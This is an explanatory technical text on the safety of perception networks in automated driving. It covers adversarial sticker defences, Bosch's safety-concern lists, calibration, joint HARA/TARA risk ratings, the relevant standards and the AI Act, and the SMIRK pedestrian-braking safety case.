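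votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2s

If 22 of 30 strips vote for "stop" and 8 for "yield", the lead is 14. A sticker touching six or fewer strips could not have changed the result, whatever its pattern.

To provide this guarantee, the network has to run 30 times on smaller inputs, and it makes more mistakes on ordinary signs because each strip shows only part of the sign. The guarantee does not apply to a sticker that touches more strips than engineers allowed for, or to a pattern that covers the whole sign, like those that Morgulis and colleagues printed. The proof also applies only after the software has found the sign and cut out the right part of the image. An attack could still stop the detector from finding the sign, leaving nothing to classify, unless engineers also certify the detector, which is harder.

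Sign memory makes any of these defences more effective against hiding attacks. As Wang and colleagues point out, the defence has to work only one of the times the car looks at a hidden sign for the car to register it, but must work every time to stop the car from registering a fake.

For end-to-end models, Bouzidi and colleagues suggest but did not test a safety filter that checks the chosen path before the car follows it. The four models they attacked had no such check, so a small change in the scores was enough to replace a safe path with a dangerous one. A filter that got its list of obstacles from the same camera images could be fooled along with the model, so the filter would probably need lidar or radar data. It would also sometimes reject a safe path.

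## Bosch's list of safety concerns for driving perception

Training a network to resist adversarial signs can make it worse at reading ordinary ones, so safety engineers need an overview of what can go wrong with a perception network. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch listed nine problems, which they called safety concerns, in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), and matched them with ten kinds of remedy. In 2024, Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first list, expanded it to fourteen concerns in four groups.

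### From nine concerns to fourteen

| Group | 2024 list | 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limited specifiability of the operational design domain | Data not a good approximation of the real world |
| Open world | Insufficient coverage of that domain | Data not a good approximation of the real world |
| Open world | Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time |
| Data | Leakage in the development cycle | Inadequate separation of test and training data |
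| Data | Insufficient labelling quality | Dependence on labelling quality |
| Data | Susceptibility to data biases | Data not a good approximation of the real world |
| Data | Domain mismatch | Data not a good approximation of the real world |
| Network | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | New |
| Network | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Unreliable confidence information |
| Network | Brittleness | Brittleness |
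| Network | Incomprehensibility | Incomprehensible behaviour |
| Evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New |
| Evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics |
| Evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations |

The largest change split the 2020 entry on unrepresentative data into four. The four new concerns are that nobody can specify every pixel of a road scene, that no finite dataset covers every scene, that some road users are rare in the data, and that engineers may record the data with a different camera from the one in the finished car. Six entries kept their content, though some have new names. The entries on confidence and metrics became broader.

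One new entry covers side effects of training choices. For example, a standard loss function penalizes mistaking a person for road no more than mistaking a bus for a truck. The other covers gaps between what developers intend, what they specify and what the network learns. Two networks can perform equally well on the same data and still fail in completely different situations.

Wrong confidence, brittleness and opacity are all in the group of concerns about the network itself. Abrecht and colleagues regard only the data and network groups as specific to deep learning, since the other concerns apply to any part of an automated driving system. They leave out end-to-end models, which raise further problems.

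### Sorting by source

Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency. They sort problems by source mainly because the same wrong output can need different remedies, as with the three missed stop signs. Engineers can also reuse a list of sources in their next project, whereas a remedy and its test results usually apply to one system and one task. Knowing the source helps a company decide which team should handle a problem.

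The concerns may overlap. For example, software that detects drift in the input can help with both domain mismatch and distributional shift over time. Abrecht and colleagues still list the two separately, because domain mismatch can depend on which cameras a company chooses, while distributional shift comes from changes in the world that the company can't prevent.

The weakness of this approach is that investigators see the wrong output first and may never find its source. The detector that relied on a white line belongs under data bias, but investigators could classify it there only after discovering that shortcut.

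### Uncertainty quantification challenges

The 2020 entry was about unreliable confidence scores. The 2024 version also distinguishes between kinds of uncertainty and notes that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty is a prediction, which tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs as its other predictions do.

Part of the cause is mathematical. Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Willers and colleagues cite a result that such networks can assign arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and an input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually stays within one of them. From then on, the gap between two classes' raw values normally grows roughly in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 0.5 gives a top score of 0.62. At ten times the distance,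 the gap is about 5 and the top score is 0.993, although the input is less familiar. Pixel values are bounded, so a real image can't move away indefinitely, but confidence need not fall as inputs become less familiar.

A car with reliable confidence scores could give more weight to another sensor, hand over to the driver or start an emergency manoeuvre when its camera network is unsure. If the network is overconfident, its scores won't trigger any of these responses.

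The remedies are mostly calibration and sampling methods that researchers have tested on driving data. Willers and colleagues consider it an open question how to decide whether a confidence measure is reliable enough. They object that the expected calibration error depends on the number of bins. For example, if 80% of 500 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, and 70% of 500 predictions with a confidence of 0.6 are correct, separate bins give an error of 0.10. One wide bin gives zero because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

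### Brittleness

Willers and colleagues attribute many of these problems to networks learning correlations in pixel data instead of meaning. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a monkey as a person when someone pastes a guitar over it. On the road, brittleness can make detections flicker, which gives the tracker and sensor fusion unstable input.

Both lists put natural disturbances and deliberate attacks under this heading, and the two can occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a perception system that detected an altered stop sign only erratically and never with stable high confidence. The system also failed when an altered sign was combined with severe sun glare or fog. These are selected cases, so they do not show how much the glare or fog added to the effect of the alteration.

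Listing adversarial and natural disturbances under one heading makes sense for a remedy such as sensor fusion, which helps against both. But Abrecht and colleagues also cite evidence that adversarial training can make a network less robust to some natural disturbances. Engineers who report a single figure for brittleness could miss this trade-off.

Attacks, unlike fog, also require engineers to specify a threat model, meaning what they assume an attacker can do. Willers and colleagues take stickers seriously but think attacks that need access to the pixel data inside a car are probably a negligible threat. In 2020, the only defences they knew of that had held up to some degree were adversarial training and a slower training method that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Their other remedies for brittleness are reliable confidence scores, targeted tests, close analysis of test results and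 regular updates.

### Incomprehensibility

Because a network builds its own features and combines them in complicated ways, engineers struggle to make a safety case, the structured argument that a car is acceptably safe. They normally support it with tools like fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures in individual parts. Willers and colleagues point out that these tools are hard to apply to a network because engineers can hardly derive a causal link between its input and its predictions.

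The 2020 list offers only one kind of remedy, which Willers and colleagues call grey-box methods, such as heatmaps and networks that report an object's attributes as well as its class. They did not expect these methods to make networks fully transparent in the foreseeable future, and warned that engineers would first have to show that the methods themselves are trustworthy.

Incomprehensibility probably doesn't fit the 2024 definition. If someone published a complete and correct explanation of a sign detector without changing the detector, the detector would no longer be incomprehensible, but it would still miss the same signs. Incomprehensibility therefore can't be the source of those misses.

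The 2020 definition avoided this problem because it covered both direct causes of a functional insufficiency and "black-box-like" characteristics that make safety hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues dropped the part about black boxes from the definition but still include the entry because it limits the safety argument.

They could call opacity an indirect source, since developers who cannot see a shortcut will leave it in the finished car, but a small testing budget has the same effect. Leakage between training and test data, and metrics that ignore safety, also mainly hide errors rather than cause them, so the older definition suits the newer list better.

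The distinction affects how engineers measure progress. They can judge a remedy for brittleness by counting missed signs before and after applying it. A heatmap doesn't change any output, so they would have to judge it by counting the weaknesses it helped them find and repair.

Of the three entries, uncertainty fits the new definition best, since a score that is too low can make the software discard a real object. Brittleness, the tendency to change the output too easily, fits less well because it is itself a functional insufficiency. Its source would be whatever in the data or training produced it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) uses "safety concern" to mean the insufficiencies themselves, which avoids this problem but gives up sorting concerns by source.

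### Confidence under attack

An attacked object may get high or low confidence, depending on the attacker's goal. A patch that hides a stop sign lowers the detector's confidence until the software discards the sign's bounding box. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmless false detections also tend to have low scores. Lowering the confidence threshold to recover the sign therefore also brings back phantom objects.

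Their defence generates an ensemble of ten slightly different detectors and measures how much they disagree. Suppose three of the ten give an attacked sign a score of 0.8 and seven give it 0.05, while all ten give a phantom 0.275. Both objects average 0.275, just below the researchers' threshold of 0.3, but the detectors disagree only about the sign. Engineers normally use disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but it can also help reveal an attack.

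Running ten detectors continuously for this protection reduced the speed of a small on-board computer from 66.9 to 5.4 images per second. At the lower rate, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 5.6 metres between images. A mode that needs less computation runs one detector and switches on the ensemble when a tracked object suddenly disappears, but it would help little if the patch had hidden the sign from the start.

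Attackers can also target the uncertainty estimate. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that make a network appear more certain than it should be, which could prevent a monitor from raising an alarm, or less certain, which could make a car slow down unnecessarily.

Even on unaltered images, a network's confidence tends to be less reliable where it is more vulnerable to attack. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sorted the test images of three photograph collections by how easily an attack could change the network's answer. The network was more likely to be overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack, while its calibration error on the most robust ones was close to zero. The link was weaker on ImageNet, the largest collection, possibly because more training data reduces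 overfitting. Its strength in a detector trained on a large driving dataset is therefore somewhat uncertain.

Poor calibration can also make a network seem robust when it is not. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that some overconfident language-processing networks resisted attacks but did much worse after the researchers applied temperature scaling. Since temperature scaling doesn't change a network's answers, the networks must have been just as vulnerable before.

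This is probably because attack algorithms search by watching how the score responds to small changes. With two classes and a score p, a small change in the gap between the raw values changes the score by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.09 at a score of 0.9 but about one millionth at 0.999999, which is almost too small to guide the search. A different search might still succeed, so engineers should calibrate a network before they test it against attacks.

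Adversarial training may help with both problems. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found that networks trained this way were generally less overconfident, and that their confidence could help reject wrong answers on clean and even attacked images. But the networks seemed to overfit to the attacks used in training, so the benefit may not extend to a new kind of sticker attack.

### Uncertainty monitors as attack alarms

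In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) tested whether uncertainty could reveal attacks on networks that segment street scenes. They attacked five such networks on Cityscapes images and calculated the entropy of the class scores at every pixel. Entropy was often higher in the attacked regions. Simple classifiers using such measures distinguished attacked from clean images with an average accuracy of 89.36%, at the best threshold for each case. Some classifiers were trained only on clean images, and the others on a single kind of attack that was not in the test.

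This is a good result for a method that needs so little computation, but a car would need a much lower error rate. If the errors were spread evenly over clean and attacked images, a camera recording 30 images per second would produce about three false alarms a second.

The attacks also altered the digital image, usually across the whole frame, while a sticker affects only a small part of it. If a sign fills 0.1% of the image and its entropy rises from zero to the maximum of 1, the average entropy of the image rises by only 0.001. A classifier that examines the full map of entropy values, which Maag and colleagues also tried, might detect stickers better.

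Their method assumes the attacker knows everything about the segmentation network but nothing about the alarm. Willers and colleagues had warned that an attacker could also target a network that detects attacks. A manufacturer that relied on this alarm would have to keep it secret in every car it sold, or show that it works even against someone who has studied it.

### Does robust training make networks easier to interpret?

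There is a plausible reason why it should. In a linear model, a simple gradient heatmap shows the weight of each pixel. An attacker who can change every pixel by ε can shift the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose 100 pixels on the letters of a sign have weights of 0.05 and 9,900 other pixels have weights of 0.001. The letters stand out in the heatmap, but the other pixels account for two-thirds of the total weight. Training against attacks tends to shrink those small weights, which would leave a cleaner heatmap.

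Experiments on deep networks also suggest that robustness and interpretability are linked. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that heatmaps from more robust networks resembled the input image more closely, and concluded that this is a general property of robust networks rather than just a side effect of adversarial training. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) also found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks were quantitatively meaningful. The link may work in reverse, since the training method in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) was designed to produce stable explanations and also made classifiers more robust.

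However, a heatmap that looks right is weak evidence. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, cautions that visualisations are the main evidence for claims that robust networks see more like people do. The tests by Adebayo and colleagues are a reason not to judge a heatmap by its appearance. Attackers can also manipulate explanations, as *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes.

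Most of this evidence comes from networks that assign one label to a whole photograph. Abrecht and colleagues exclude that task from their list because driving requires locating each object. An engineer could reasonably expect adversarial training to make a pedestrian detector's heatmaps tidier, but would still have to check whether the tidier heatmaps helped find real faults.

### A different grouping, and the influence on ISO/PAS 8800

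The German research project KI Absicherung ("Safe AI for Automated Driving") used the 2020 concerns to structure its safety argument. In its survey of the field, however, the project groups methods by what engineers can do, with separate parts on training data, robust training, adversarial attacks, interpretability and uncertainty. This splits up brittleness, which Bosch lists as a single concern. According to the survey, resistance to attacks may be more a matter of security, while resistance to noise and weather is highly relevant to safety.

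That division matches the boundary between the standards and makes it harder to overlook a conflict between the two kinds of robustness. Grouping by method helps an engineer find a technique, but it does not show which problems lack one. Bosch's table of remedies shows these gaps. In 2020 it listed reliable confidence scores for five of the nine concerns, but only grey-box methods for incomprehensibility. Abrecht and colleagues also discuss a scheme of five properties that networks lack, such as robustness and explainability, but object that it does not identify the underlying sources.

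Part of the research behind the 2020 paper was done within KI Absicherung, so the project does not count as an independent endorsement of the list. But the idea has spread to other companies. Schwalbe (2023), then at the supplier Continental, used almost the same definition of a safety concern in a presentation. Schnitzer, at Siemens, based a method for safety cases on the concept and applied it to a driverless regional train.

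Abrecht and colleagues state that the concerns also inspired ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its introduction proposes a causal model of the sources of functional insufficiencies, which is very close to Bosch's approach. An ISO draft dated August 2024 has a heading on "alignment of intention", which resembles one of the two concerns that Bosch's engineers had just added.

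These similarities make some influence plausible but do not prove it. The introduction to ISO's specification doesn't mention Bosch and describes the document as an extension of ISO 21448, from which Bosch's engineers also took their chain of cause and effect. ISO and Bosch may therefore have each developed the idea from that standard. ISO lists the specification as due for revision, so its wording may change.

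## A joint safety and security risk assessment from Karlsruhe

Bosch's engineers sorted their fourteen safety concerns by source rather than by potential harm. Pavlitska and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology rated the risks for a camera perception module. They assessed each weakness of the network twice, using HARA for hazards on the road and TARA for threats from an attacker. They concluded that the importance of a weakness depends on whether the analyst is concerned with safety or security.

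### Five limitations

The study covers five limitations of neural networks: generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. A network that generalizes poorly fails on objects or conditions missing from its training data. An inefficient one delivers its output too late for the car to brake or steer. Lack of explainability is another name for opacity. An implausible output describes something impossible in the real world, such as a pedestrian floating in the air. A network that lacks robustness changes its output when its input changes slightly, which makes it vulnerable to adversarial examples.

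Explainability and robustness correspond closely to Bosch's incomprehensibility and brittleness. Efficiency has no counterpart on Bosch's list, although a correct detection is useless if it arrives after the car has passed the stop sign. Bosch lists wrong confidence scores separately, but the Karlsruhe taxonomy does not.

### Two procedures for one module

HARA and TARA both start from a definition of the module, whose function is to interpret the driving environment correctly in all kinds of conditions. For HARA, Pavlitska and colleagues looked for ways this function could fail and the resulting hazards. For TARA, they listed six assets that an attacker might compromise. They set aside the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the training and update pipeline because the network's limitations do not directly affect them. The remaining three were the integrity of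 the sensor data, the behaviour of the network and the outputs it passes to the planner.

Each asset has properties that need protection. For example, the outputs must arrive on time (availability), and attackers must not be able to corrupt them (integrity). For opacity, the researchers chose non-repudiation, a security term for the ability to prove afterwards what happened and who or what caused it.

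The HARA entries for the two limitations that match opacity and adversarial vulnerability include the following.

| Limitation | Hazard | Controllability | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Engineers cannot validate or debug the network, which hides failures during operation | C3: the driver is unaware of the malfunction | Make perception failures possible to monitor and trace |
| Robustness | An adversarial input causes a wrong classification, and the car crashes or misses an object | C3: no driver to fall back on at Level 4 and above | Make perception robust against manipulation of sensor inputs or the environment |

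In TARA, robustness has three threats and explainability has one.

| Limitation | Threat | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | An attacker causes an error that goes unnoticed because nobody can trace the network's decisions | Medium: traceability gap | Medium | Explanation methods and logging |
| Robustness | An attacker places a crafted object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High | Robust training and detection of attacks |
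| Robustness | An attacker adds manipulated images to the training data | High: easy injection | High | Monitoring of the dataset's integrity |
| Robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High | Physical robustness and adversarial training |

Some of these ratings are hard to compare because they are based on different kinds of car. The robustness hazard gets C3 because a Level 4 car has no driver to take over. An implausible output, such as a false obstacle, gets only C2 because a driver might regain control. The false obstacle would also get C3 in a Level 4 car. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that implausible outputs have a relatively low impact on safety, but this could be partly because they assumed a driver.

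*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that controllability generally rises to C3 from Level 3 up. The controllability rating then no longer distinguishes hazards, so the ASIL depends only on severity and exposure. For a possibly fatal error in a driverless car (S3 and C3), the exposure rating alone decides whether the result is ASIL A or ASIL D.

The data-poisoning threat also fits badly into the analysis because it targets the training pipeline, an asset the researchers had excluded. Their rating of "easy injection" is plausible for a dataset compiled from public images, but probably too high for a manufacturer that records its own data and controls who can edit it.

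### Why exposure does not fit an attacker

Exposure measures how often a car is in the situation that makes a failure dangerous. In an example from *SaSeVAL* (2021), a method for testing safety and security together, an automated car fails to warn its driver of roadworks and hand back control, and could crash into the workers. The exposure rating, E3, comes from statistics on roadworks. Combined with a severity rating of S3 and a controllability rating of C3, it gives ASIL C.

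This approach works because roadworks don't appear in response to a fault in the car's warning system. If N errors occur at random times, the expected number that coincide with a dangerous situation is

N × P(dangerous situation)

Suppose a car spends 0.5% of its driving time in situations where missing a vehicle ahead would cause a crash. ISO 26262 would typically rate this exposure as E2. Of 200 random errors, only one on average would occur in one of these situations.

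Weather requires a slightly different calculation, because fog both causes network errors and makes the road more dangerous. But engineers can still estimate how much time a car spends in fog and how often its detector fails there. Where fog forms doesn't depend on which junctions are the ones where a missed car would do most harm.

An attacker can do exactly that. The expected number of dangerous errors becomes

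N × P(dangerous situation | the attacker chose the time and place)

and this probability could be close to 1. If all 200 errors came from stickers at carefully chosen junctions, almost all of them could be dangerous. An analyst who used E2 would underestimate the danger of each error by a factor of up to 200. For a hazard with S3 and C3, the resulting level would be ASIL B, although the attacker can create the dangerous situation at will.

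Rating every attack E4 would not solve the problem, since most cars may never encounter an adversarial sticker. TARA avoids this by rating feasibility instead of exposure. Pavlitska and colleagues use both procedures but don't fully separate accidents from attacks. Their HARA gives an exposure rating to a hazard from adversarial inputs, while their TARA includes a previously unseen object that makes the network fail and rates its feasibility as medium because it is a "rare input". Rarity justifies a low exposure rating in ordinary traffic, but it hardly hinders an attacker, who can build a strange object and leave it on the road.

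The feasibility of a sticker attack also varies more than a single "medium" rating suggests. The same attack can go from very low to high feasibility once someone publishes instructions for it. In the tests on production cars, most altered signs never worked, while a few worked every time. A manufacturer would have to rate its own model and repeat the rating when new attacks appear.

Exposure can be difficult to estimate even without an attacker. In *The quantitative risk norm* (2020), Warg, Johansson, Sanfridson and others argue that the HARA in ISO 26262 is not directly suitable for automated driving. An automated car can face a vast number of situations, and its own decisions affect how often it meets them. For example, a car that leaves the motorway when fog is forecast has less exposure to fog than one that continues. Warg et al. instead propose setting a maximum frequency for each class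 of consequence. This would work well for weather, but the frequency of attacks would be much harder to estimate because it depends on what people decide to do.

### Opacity as a hazard

Pavlitska and colleagues include opacity in their HARA, yet they write that lack of explainability is "not directly hazardous". They say it undermines traceability, which limits safety validation and makes stealthy attacks easier. That description is more convincing than listing opacity as a hazard, because a hazard in HARA is something the car might do, such as driving through a stop sign. Being unable to debug a network is a problem for its developers.

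The controllability rating has a similar problem. The driver is unaware of the malfunction, and would still be unaware of it even if engineers understood every feature of the network. The driver needs a timely warning, which depends on a monitor or a reliable confidence score. The C3 rating therefore seems to describe a failure to signal uncertainty more than opacity.

In TARA, opacity doesn't make an individual attack much easier either. An attacker can design a sticker with a public network and test it on a car, whether or not the manufacturer can interpret its own network. Opacity mainly affects what happens after an attack. If nobody can tell why the car failed to detect a truck, the manufacturer may attribute the crash to ordinary error and leave the weakness in place, so the attacker can reuse the same pattern.

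The two treatments for this threat, explanation methods and logging, serve different purposes. With good logs of the camera images and the network version, investigators could identify a sticker attack without an explanation of the network's features. An explanation method could then help engineers find out which features the sticker affected and whether other patterns would have the same effect.

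An assessment could instead treat opacity as a source of error in the other ratings. Suppose engineers believe that their detector misses stop signs only in dense fog, where the car spends 0.5% of its time, and so choose E2. But the detector also depends on the white line across the road, and one stop in twenty has no line. The triggering conditions are then about ten times as common as the engineers assumed, and E3 would be a better rating. With S3 and C3, this moves the hazard from ASIL B to C. The network's opacity led to the engineers' mistake, but the hazard is still that the car drives through a stop sign.

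This treatment would also avoid counting the same danger twice, once for the missed sign and once for the inability to explain it. But a company could easily overlook opacity without a separate row for it, and a row with a safety goal makes someone responsible for it. A manufacturer could get the same benefit by requiring engineers to record with each exposure rating which triggering conditions they looked for, and how.

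### Where uncertainty appears

Neither analysis has a row for wrong confidence, but it appears indirectly under two other limitations. The study's concept of plausibility covers networks that produce impossible results with high confidence, and uncertainty estimation is one of the remedies for poor generalization. The TARA gives a high risk rating to the threat that a shift in the data leads to missed detections, and lists uncertainty estimation and retraining as the treatment. For unseen objects, it lists data augmentation and out-of-distribution detection.

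But an uncertainty estimate can itself fail in an unfamiliar scene, as the calibration tests showed. The analysis lists these estimates as a safety measure without including a hazard for this failure.

Plausibility checks can't fill the gap. They catch a pedestrian who floats in the air or a car that jumps ten metres between two images, but if fog hid a pedestrian and the software predicted an empty road, they would not catch the error, because empty roads are common. In Tempe, each of the software's main predictions was plausible on its own, since a vehicle can drive along the next lane and an unknown object can stand still.

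A separate entry could cover a network that misses a pedestrian but remains confident, so a Level 3 car neither slows down nor asks the driver to take over. In a city, where a collision could be fatal (S3), pedestrians are common (E4) and the driver gets no warning (C3), the rating would be ASIL D. If the network's confidence fell early enough for a takeover request, most drivers might be able to respond, which would justify C2 and ASIL C. Calibration would lower the risk by giving the driver a chance to correct the detection error, which would be the same in both cases.

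A remedy for one limitation can also worsen another. For example, an ensemble of networks needs extra computation, which could delay the output. The study's HARA lists late output as a separate hazard, rated C3 because the driver cannot override the system in time. Efficiency therefore belongs in the taxonomy, even though it is less specific to neural networks than the other limitations.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

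Pavlitska and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that its ratings are subjective. They assigned the levels themselves, without incident data or a panel of other experts, and describe the analysis as deliberately qualitative. It covers only cameras, so it does not consider how much radar or lidar would reduce each risk.

Companies' own assessments share some of this weakness. *SAFARI* (2026), which tests language models on HARA documents from industry, notes that the core ratings of severity, exposure and controllability still depend on expert judgement. Small disagreements over these ratings can add up. One analyst might rate a hazard S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D, while another might choose the next lower value on each scale (S2, E3 and C2) and get ASIL A.

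An ASIL may also not be the right measure. ISO 26262 assigns ASILs to hazards from malfunctions, but a network that misses an unfamiliar object may be working as designed. Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish the two cases in an example about hands-off driving at Level 2. A perception component checks whether the road is suitable, for instance whether its lane markings are clear. If it wrongly approves the road, drivers may take their hands off the wheel when they still need to steer.

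Abbaspour and colleagues rated this hazard S2 and C2, and their HARA required only ordinary quality management ("QM"). Their table allows QM for those ratings only at E1 or E2; E3 would require ASIL A. In a parallel analysis under ISO 21448, they used the same severity and controllability ratings but still had to assess the remaining risk. The acceptance criterion could be, for example, that the system is at least as safe as the one it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh any new risks. They then traced a possible cause to a hidden problem in what the network had learned.

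The researchers assumed that the remaining risk was too high, so the example does not show how often a component rated QM is dangerous, only that a low rating for malfunctions does not justify skipping an analysis of the network's performance. The Karlsruhe study would be easier to use if it separated malfunctions from performance problems, because engineers can reduce the risk of a memory fault with a backup processor, but a second copy of the same network would miss the same object.

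Despite these weaknesses, some of its results seem likely to hold even if the ratings change. Poor generalization and lack of robustness come out as high risks in TARA, and both can directly produce a wrong output that leads to a crash. An analyst who lowered several of the individual ratings would still have good reason to work on these two first. The medium risk for opacity is much less certain, because it depends on whether opacity should have a rating at all.

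### What the standards and the AI Act require

Pavlitska and colleagues also compared how standards and laws treat the limitations. Their text and table seem inconsistent on whether ISO/PAS 8800 covers explainability. Priyadershi and colleagues support the text by citing Annex D, which lists explainability as a safety-related property. They also point to clauses that require developers to identify AI errors and the weaknesses behind them. To satisfy such a clause, a developer must learn something about causes, but doesn't necessarily have to make the whole network understandable.

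For uncertainty, Priyadershi and colleagues use ISO/PAS 8800 and guidance from the University of York to derive three criteria for monitoring a car in operation. Developers need a signal that the car can compute while driving, a way to detect anomalies and a safety indicator that they keep up to date. A confidence measure could help with all three, but calibration does not appear in any of them. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves technical choices open, as it focuses on machine learning in general rather than the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks (ISO, 2024).

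ISO 21448 covers wrong confidence if it contributes to a hazard in a fault-free car. The standard also requires developers to identify triggering conditions and trace them to functional insufficiencies, which is hard for an opaque network, whose features nobody understands. Adversarial inputs fall on the unclear boundary between ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to make a safety case. The case would have to address prediction uncertainty, opacity and adversarial vulnerability wherever they affect its argument. Developers have considerable freedom in choosing their evidence. This suits a field whose methods change quickly, but it makes the result depend heavily on how critically an assessor examines the case.

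ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies to all industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Its topics include explainable AI and adversarial robustness. As a technical report, it provides information and sets no requirements.

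That may change with a three-part technical specification under the same title, TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance, in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. The new documents look like a successor to the 2024 ISO/IEC report, but the British standards body BSI still lists that report as current, and nothing in the entries for the new parts indicates that they will replace it.

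The EU AI Act has the most explicit requirements on adversarial attacks. High-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure, and the Act names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. These systems must also be transparent enough for the people who deploy them to interpret their output. The Act requires providers to state how accurate a system is, but does not separately require calibrated confidence scores.

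These requirements do not apply directly to cars, however. The Act puts motor vehicles in a group of products that already have their own approval laws, and the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A carmaker therefore can't treat compliance with the AI Act as a substitute for vehicle approval, and the effect on perception networks will depend on those new rules.

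The Act and ISO/PAS 8800 also define AI differently. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act's definition as so broad that it could include any sufficiently complex rule-based software. ISO/PAS 8800's narrower definition covers models that human knowledge does not completely define. A perception network is AI under both definitions, but a hand-written object tracker might count only under the Act.

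### Should the analysis start with the car's behaviour?

Nolte and colleagues, of the Technical University of Braunschweig and several companies, including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, object to separating AI from other technology too early. They argue that engineers should analyse hazards at the level of the vehicle's behaviour and leave open what causes them. A pedestrian is in the same danger whether the car fails to brake because of a broken wire, a dirty sensor or a badly trained network. Much of the difficulty also comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, and it would remain if the car's software were written by hand.

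In a hypothetical case, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is to follow the lane too fast to stop in time. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The analysis traces the danger to a specification that omitted hidden areas where a pedestrian might be.

A short calculation supports their point. Suppose the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, the car takes half a second to respond, and it brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at roughly 32 km/h. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 41 km/h or less. A better detector would not help, because no camera can see through a parked van. An analysis that began with the five limitations of neural networks could easily miss this hazard.

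But the safety goal gives engineers little help in repairing a network. "Prevent collisions with vulnerable road users" applies equally to a detector that is overconfident in fog, one that has learned a shortcut and one that a sticker can fool. These faults need different data, tests and remedies. The case study itself adds an AI-specific requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues also accept that AI components have risks of their own, including that networks can react strongly to slight changes in their input. They present their approach as a starting point, and note that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already analysed safety at the system level but gives little guidance on connecting that analysis to the AI components.

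The objection is therefore a good argument about where to begin the analysis, and accepting it would improve the Karlsruhe method. HARA and TARA could share one list of dangerous behaviours, such as failing to stop for a pedestrian or braking hard on an empty motorway. Each behaviour would be a hazard in HARA and would lead to a damage scenario in TARA. Nolte and colleagues mention faults and insufficiencies as possible causes but not attacks, which TARA would add. Engineers could then look for ways that poor generalization, wrong confidence or an adversarial input might produce each behaviour. Opacity would no longer need its own severity rating, but the engineers would have to state how far it limits their confidence that they have found all the causes.

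## The public safety case for the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

After rating the hazards, engineers must argue in a safety case that the finished system is safe enough. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for a neural network in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the software, data and test results. They believe it was the first complete, open safety case for a learned component in driver assistance. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians, but only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

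The test counts are public, so readers can check the argument against them. The main weakness they show is in the part of SMIRK that handles uncertainty.

### From a radar echo to the brakes

SMIRK is a Level 1 system, so the driver does everything except the emergency braking. A radar tracks objects ahead. If an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a widely used object detector that SMIRK's developers trained to find pedestrians. If the detector finds one with a confidence of at least 0.448, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image inside the bounding box resembles the training data. Hand-written rules then reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

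The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. It learned from the training images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar objects badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and leaves the driver in control. SMIRK never reassesses an object it has rejected. The monitor is off for objects within 10 metres of the car, where it proved unreliable.

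Both the monitor and the rules can only cancel braking, so they protect only against "ghost braking" for something that isn't a pedestrian.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads between open green fields, at speeds up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. It includes no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

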